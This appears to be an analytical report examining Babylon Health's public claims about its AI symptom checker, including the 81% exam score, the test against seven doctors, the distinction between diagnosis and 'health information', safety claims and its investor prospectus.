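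Start-ups often build rough prototypes for demonstrations. According to Powell, the designer who told WIRED about a colleague's night in the office described the result as a functional demo, so the new screens may have had a working model behind them. Harvey's complaint is mostly about appearance. He does not describe staff also arranging for the software to give the right answers, which would be much worse.

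Parsa gave the other demonstration in June 2018, at a live-streamed event at the Royal College of Physicians in London. He played a video of someone getting a diagnosis through a new video call portal in Babylon's app. "None of this is a show," he told the audience, promising that all of it would reach the market. Two former senior employees told Sifted that the video was a mock-up by a marketing firm. One of them said that Babylon had developed several of the elements but the portal as a whole did not yet exist.

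Parsa's promise implied the product was not yet on sale, but "none of this is a show" would have led listeners to think they were watching working software. Harvey had left by then, so this is one of the few accusations about the technology that do not depend on him.

Babylon later took the video of the speech off its website and social media. One of the former employees linked this to criticism of the company for calling its chatbot a "diagnostics" tool. Babylon said at the time that it often removed old content to make way for new.

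### The exam score

Parsa's main news that evening was that Babylon's AI had done well in the MRCGP, the final exam for trainee GPs. The Royal College of General Practitioners sets this exam; a separate body, the Royal College of Physicians, hosted the event. Babylon Health's press release, *Babylon AI Achieves Equivalent Accuracy With Human Doctors in Global Healthcare First* (2018), gave the AI's score as 81% and the average pass mark over five years as 72%.

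Sifted and MedCity News both describe the 72% as the average score of human doctors. But a pass mark is normally the lowest score needed to pass, and successful candidates often do better, so a score of 81% would mean that the software had passed, not that it had beaten the average doctor. Babylon encouraged the confusion by writing of the "average pass mark" for "real-life doctors", and Forbes reported in a headline that the AI had beaten doctors on a clinical exam.

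Babylon tested the software on its own set of 51 practice questions rather than the real exam, because the college does not publish past papers. Razzaki and colleagues took 15 from the college's online self-test to represent the exam's written knowledge test. They adapted the other 36 from two revision books for the clinical skills test, in which candidates have to question a patient. The software received all the facts at once for the written questions, but for the clinical ones it received the patient's main complaint and then only the facts it asked about.

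An answer counted as correct if the right disease was among the software's first three suggestions. The software got 13 of the 15 written questions right (86.7%) and 27 of the 36 clinical ones (75.0%). Razzaki and colleagues never mention 81%, but the figure probably came from averaging those two percentages, which gives just under 81%. Counting every question equally gives 40 out of 51, or 78%. That is weak evidence that the software was better than the pass mark, because a system that gets 72% of such questions right on average would score 40 or more about one time in five.

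The rule about three suggestions is a more serious problem. In *Paper Review*, Coiera (2018), a professor of medical informatics, pointed out that human candidates presumably had to give a single answer. Counting only the first suggestion reversed another of Babylon's own results. On 30 cases from an earlier study of symptom checkers, the software put the right disease in its top three 96.7% of the time, compared with 90.3% for doctors. When only the first suggestion counted, doctors led by 75.3% to 70.0%. Babylon did not publish an exam score for first suggestions alone.

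Coiera also objected that Babylon left out cases its software could not handle, while the doctors were not allowed to skip the ones they found difficult. Harvey told MedCity News that Babylon had cherry-picked the exam questions. The published method shows that Babylon chose questions about diagnosis and left out those about managing an illness. It does not show that staff picked questions they knew the software would get right, and Harvey had already left the company.

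His other objection is better supported. He said that an exam candidate might have to choose the best treatment or show empathy, which are different skills from naming a disease. Razzaki and colleagues acknowledged this in their paper and warned that the result did not show the software could pass the full exam. A few days later, Parsa said in an interview for Digital Health News' *Babylon Health says AI abilities 'on par with human doctors'* (2018) that it had done so, and called it "incredible" that a machine had passed "with flying colours" at the first attempt.

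In the same interview, Parsa said he was surprised by how quickly the AI learned, and described its components as sitting "on top of a deep learning engine". The model in his researchers' paper was based on doctors' estimates instead, and Babylon's employees did most of what looked like learning.

The Royal College of General Practitioners quickly objected. Its vice-chair, Martin Marshall, called the claims "dubious", according to MobiHealthNews, and its chair, Helen Stokes-Lampard, said no independently verified, peer-reviewed research supported them. Sifted reported that Parsa called the college's response an example of "national stupidity".

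Holding the event at the Royal College of Physicians may have made Babylon's claims look more authoritative than they were. Finnikin, a GP and researcher, argued in the comment piece *Babylon’s ‘chatbot’ claims were no more than clever PR* that the venue suggested the college's endorsement. He also noted that Babylon had laid out its paper like a journal article, with its own name in place of the journal's. The college's president, Andrew Goddard, was more guarded at the event than the publicity was. He called AI "the future" but said of how soon it would arrive, "I will wait and see", according to Free Malaysia Today's *‘High-performing’ cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive* (2018). Harvey told MedCity News that the college distanced itself from Babylon a few months later. The college did not answer the reporter's questions about this.

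Babylon told Finnikin's publisher, the GP magazine Pulse, that researchers routinely share early findings and that it would publish a longer, peer-reviewed study later in 2018. Baker and colleagues published the study in November 2020, but they left out the exam and did not defend the 81% score. Their paper mostly reports the other test that Babylon had announced in June 2018, though Powell calls it a rebuttal of Babylon's critics. It adds confidence intervals and the full set of test cases, which answers some of the criticism of that test.

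### The test against seven doctors

That other test produced a headline figure of 80%, which is easy to mistake for the exam score. Independent doctors wrote 100 vignettes, and GPs, some of them Babylon employees, played the patients. These mock patients consulted the software and up to four of the seven GPs Babylon had hired for the experiment. The hired GPs and the software each listed possible diseases and advised where the patient should go.

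| | Babylon | Average of seven doctors | Average without Doctor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists that included the right disease (recall) | 80.0% | 83.9% | 87.3% |
| Share of listed diseases that were right (precision) | 44.4% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
| Safe triage advice | 97.0% | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Appropriate triage advice | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.6% |

The last column, calculated from the published results, tests one of Coiera's objections, that without Doctor B the humans beat Babylon on every measure of diagnosis. He was right, although the gap in precision is only 0.3 percentage points. Doctor B saw the most patients and had by far the lowest recall. Removing the worst performer after seeing the results favors the doctors, but it shows how much the comparison depended on one person.

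Babylon keeps its lead on safety after the change. Advice counted as safe if it was at least as urgent as the minimum set by an outside judge, so a very cautious system could score well by sending everyone to hospital. The similar figures for appropriate advice suggest that Babylon's software did not do this. The safety result is the paper's best for Babylon, though it comes from doctors playing invented patients.

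Babylon's publicity also left out less flattering results. Three of its own GPs repeated the safety assessment and judged the software's advice safe in 90%, 81% and 90% of cases, but the press release gave only the outside judge's 97%. The GPs were also stricter with the human doctors, so the software still scored slightly higher than the doctors did. One in-house GP rated 48 of the software's 100 lists of diseases "poor", compared with an average of 16% for the doctors' lists. The ratings improved when the researchers adjusted the software to give shorter lists.

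The press release also included a 98% accuracy figure for the AI on the conditions that GPs see most often. The researchers calculated it from the same 100 vignettes by giving more weight to common diseases, so a handful of cases largely determined the score. One doctor's score fell from 81% to 52%, mainly because the doctor had missed one very common disease.

In November 2018, Fraser, Coiera and Wong published *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers* in The Lancet. They concluded that Babylon had no convincing evidence that its system could outperform doctors "in any realistic situation", and that the system might do "significantly worse". According to Postelnicu, in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*, they said it was impossible to know how the software would perform on a larger, randomised set of cases, or with patients entering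 their own symptoms. They also praised the company for publishing its methods.

Babylon replied in a statement to The Times that its chatbot had matched doctors "on specific primary care cases under test conditions". That is a fair summary of the study and a much smaller claim than those Babylon had made in June. The results also did not apply to the app patients had when Parsa announced them, because Babylon had not yet released the model it tested.

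### Diagnosis or "health information"

Babylon often promised diagnosis in its publicity. Powell quotes Parsa telling the Financial Times in 2017 that doctors could reach a diagnosis in half the time "if we give the machine diagnosis to the doctor up front".

Babylon was more cautious in its footnotes. Razzaki and colleagues put "diagnosis" in the title of their paper but explained in a note that they were not suggesting the chatbot diagnosed anyone. A similar note in Babylon's press release says the technology offers "health information, rather than a medical diagnosis, for regulatory reasons". So the company was comparing its software with doctors on a test of diagnosis while classing the software as an information service. A user looking at a list of likely diseases would have found that distinction hard to see.

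Parsa did say publicly that AI could not look after a patient on its own and was "never going to replace a doctor", according to *Can a bot take over primary care*, an article based on a BBC report. But the software's diagnosis is still a diagnosis even if a doctor checks it afterwards.

The wording had legal consequences. According to Powell, Babylon described its symptom checker in 2018 as a class 1 medical device, the lowest-risk category. In 2020 Britain's medical devices regulator, the MHRA, issued guidance that even an "indicative diagnosis" might count as direct diagnosis if the device was for ordinary users. It also announced that it would reclassify Babylon's devices.

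Watkins believes the MHRA had already told Babylon in 2018 to remove its publicity about the exam, because the company had falsely presented the software as able to diagnose. Harvey suspects that pressure came from the medical colleges. Both men were outside the company by then, and the bodies concerned have confirmed neither explanation.

### "100 per cent safe"

According to IE University, Babylon based its claim that its software was 100% safe on the 2016 test of its decision trees, in which doctors scored 98% for safety and nurses 97%. In 2017, Watkins began posting his recordings. In several of them, he described symptoms of a heart attack or a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal lung blockage, and the chatbot reassured him that he could deal with the problem at home. Powell says the software also asked a 66-year-old woman with breast pain whether she was pregnant, then did not suggest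 breast cancer as a possible cause.

Watkins was looking for failures, so his recordings cannot show how common they were. But one genuine failure is enough to disprove a claim of perfect safety, and he posted dozens. Babylon's own 2018 figures also contradict that claim, since the outside judge considered the new model's advice unsafe in 3 cases out of 100. Undark reported in 2019 that people had used the symptom checker more than 1.7 million times. At a rate of 3%, about 51,000 of those sessions would have ended in unsafe advice. The real rate could have been much higher or lower, because the vignettes did not represent ordinary users and many people may have used the older software.

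Babylon responded inconsistently to Watkins's criticism. He told MedCity News that the company at first ignored him and denied that there was any safety problem. He also said that a journalist emailed him in the summer of 2018 to say that Babylon's medical director, Mobasher Butt, had claimed the videos were edited to make the chatbot look bad. After Watkins publicly debated the company in February 2020, Babylon called him a "Twitter troll" in a press release. It denied that the chatbot made significant errors in triage but also said that it had fixed any issues immediately, though there would have been none to fix if Watkins had faked the failures by editing his videos.

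A former senior employee told Sifted that Babylon also commissioned Dominic Cummings, the strategist behind the Brexit campaign, to write an internal report on how to fight bad publicity. This may have been ordinary public relations, but a company confident in its safety record could have answered Watkins more convincingly by publishing the results of real consultations.

### What investors read

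Babylon described its symptom checker more carefully when it wrote for investors. Babylon Holdings' *Form F-4* (2021), a preliminary prospectus filed with the US securities regulator that July, says that users answer questions and see "possibly matching conditions" and potential next steps. This accurately describes the probabilistic model, and would also fit many simpler products.

In the prospectus, Babylon described its technology as a whole in bolder terms, calling it "world-leading" and "AI-powered". It also claimed to have designed its AI architecture "over the last decade", although the company was only eight years old and had started building the probabilistic model in 2017.

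Babylon gave investors a partial account of how its AI worked. It emphasised that its clinicians could see how the software reached a conclusion and that the software could estimate its own uncertainty. Both are real advantages of a probabilistic model over many neural networks. The company also disclosed that its systems could use "clinician input" where data was scarce or poor. A careful reader would have learned that doctors supplied some of the numbers, but not that the links between diseases and symptoms depended on doctors' estimates, which Baker and colleagues had reported the year before.

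Babylon presented its work in Asia as proof that it could quickly adapt its AI to new populations. Its platform for Prudential covered 11 countries and 9 languages, with 14 epidemiological models. The prospectus mentions teams of local clinicians who reviewed how the AI used data. Sifted's sources described the same work as a costly surprise.

Babylon's public claims conflict most clearly with the staff accounts on how well its products worked together. Babylon told investors that its rivals relied on "decoupled and disjointed" software, while its own platform allowed "cohesive" products and a single view of each member. A former employee told Sifted that Babylon's tools did not share patients' answers about smoking. The employee gave no date, so the company could have solved the problem by 2021. But the employee also said that poor integration had held back the plan for an "intelligent everything-health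 app".

Investors could also see that Babylon made most of its money from providing or managing care, not from software. Licensing its digital platform brought in 31% of its $79.3 million revenue in 2020. The AI was supposed to make the care cheaper. "Our AI and automation reduce the human capital intensity of providing healthcare," the company wrote, but it did not say how much of the savings came from AI and how much from ordinary automation, such as software that processes referrals and prescriptions.

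Powell found the same vagueness in the company material and press coverage she studied from 2016 to 2023, none of which gave a specific or consistent description of the AI. More than half of the newspaper articles she collected mentioned robots. Her criticism is fair of the publicity but not of Babylon's researchers, who had publicly explained where the model's numbers came from. Journalists and investors could have read their 2018 paper, which Babylon offered for download on the night of Parsa's speech.
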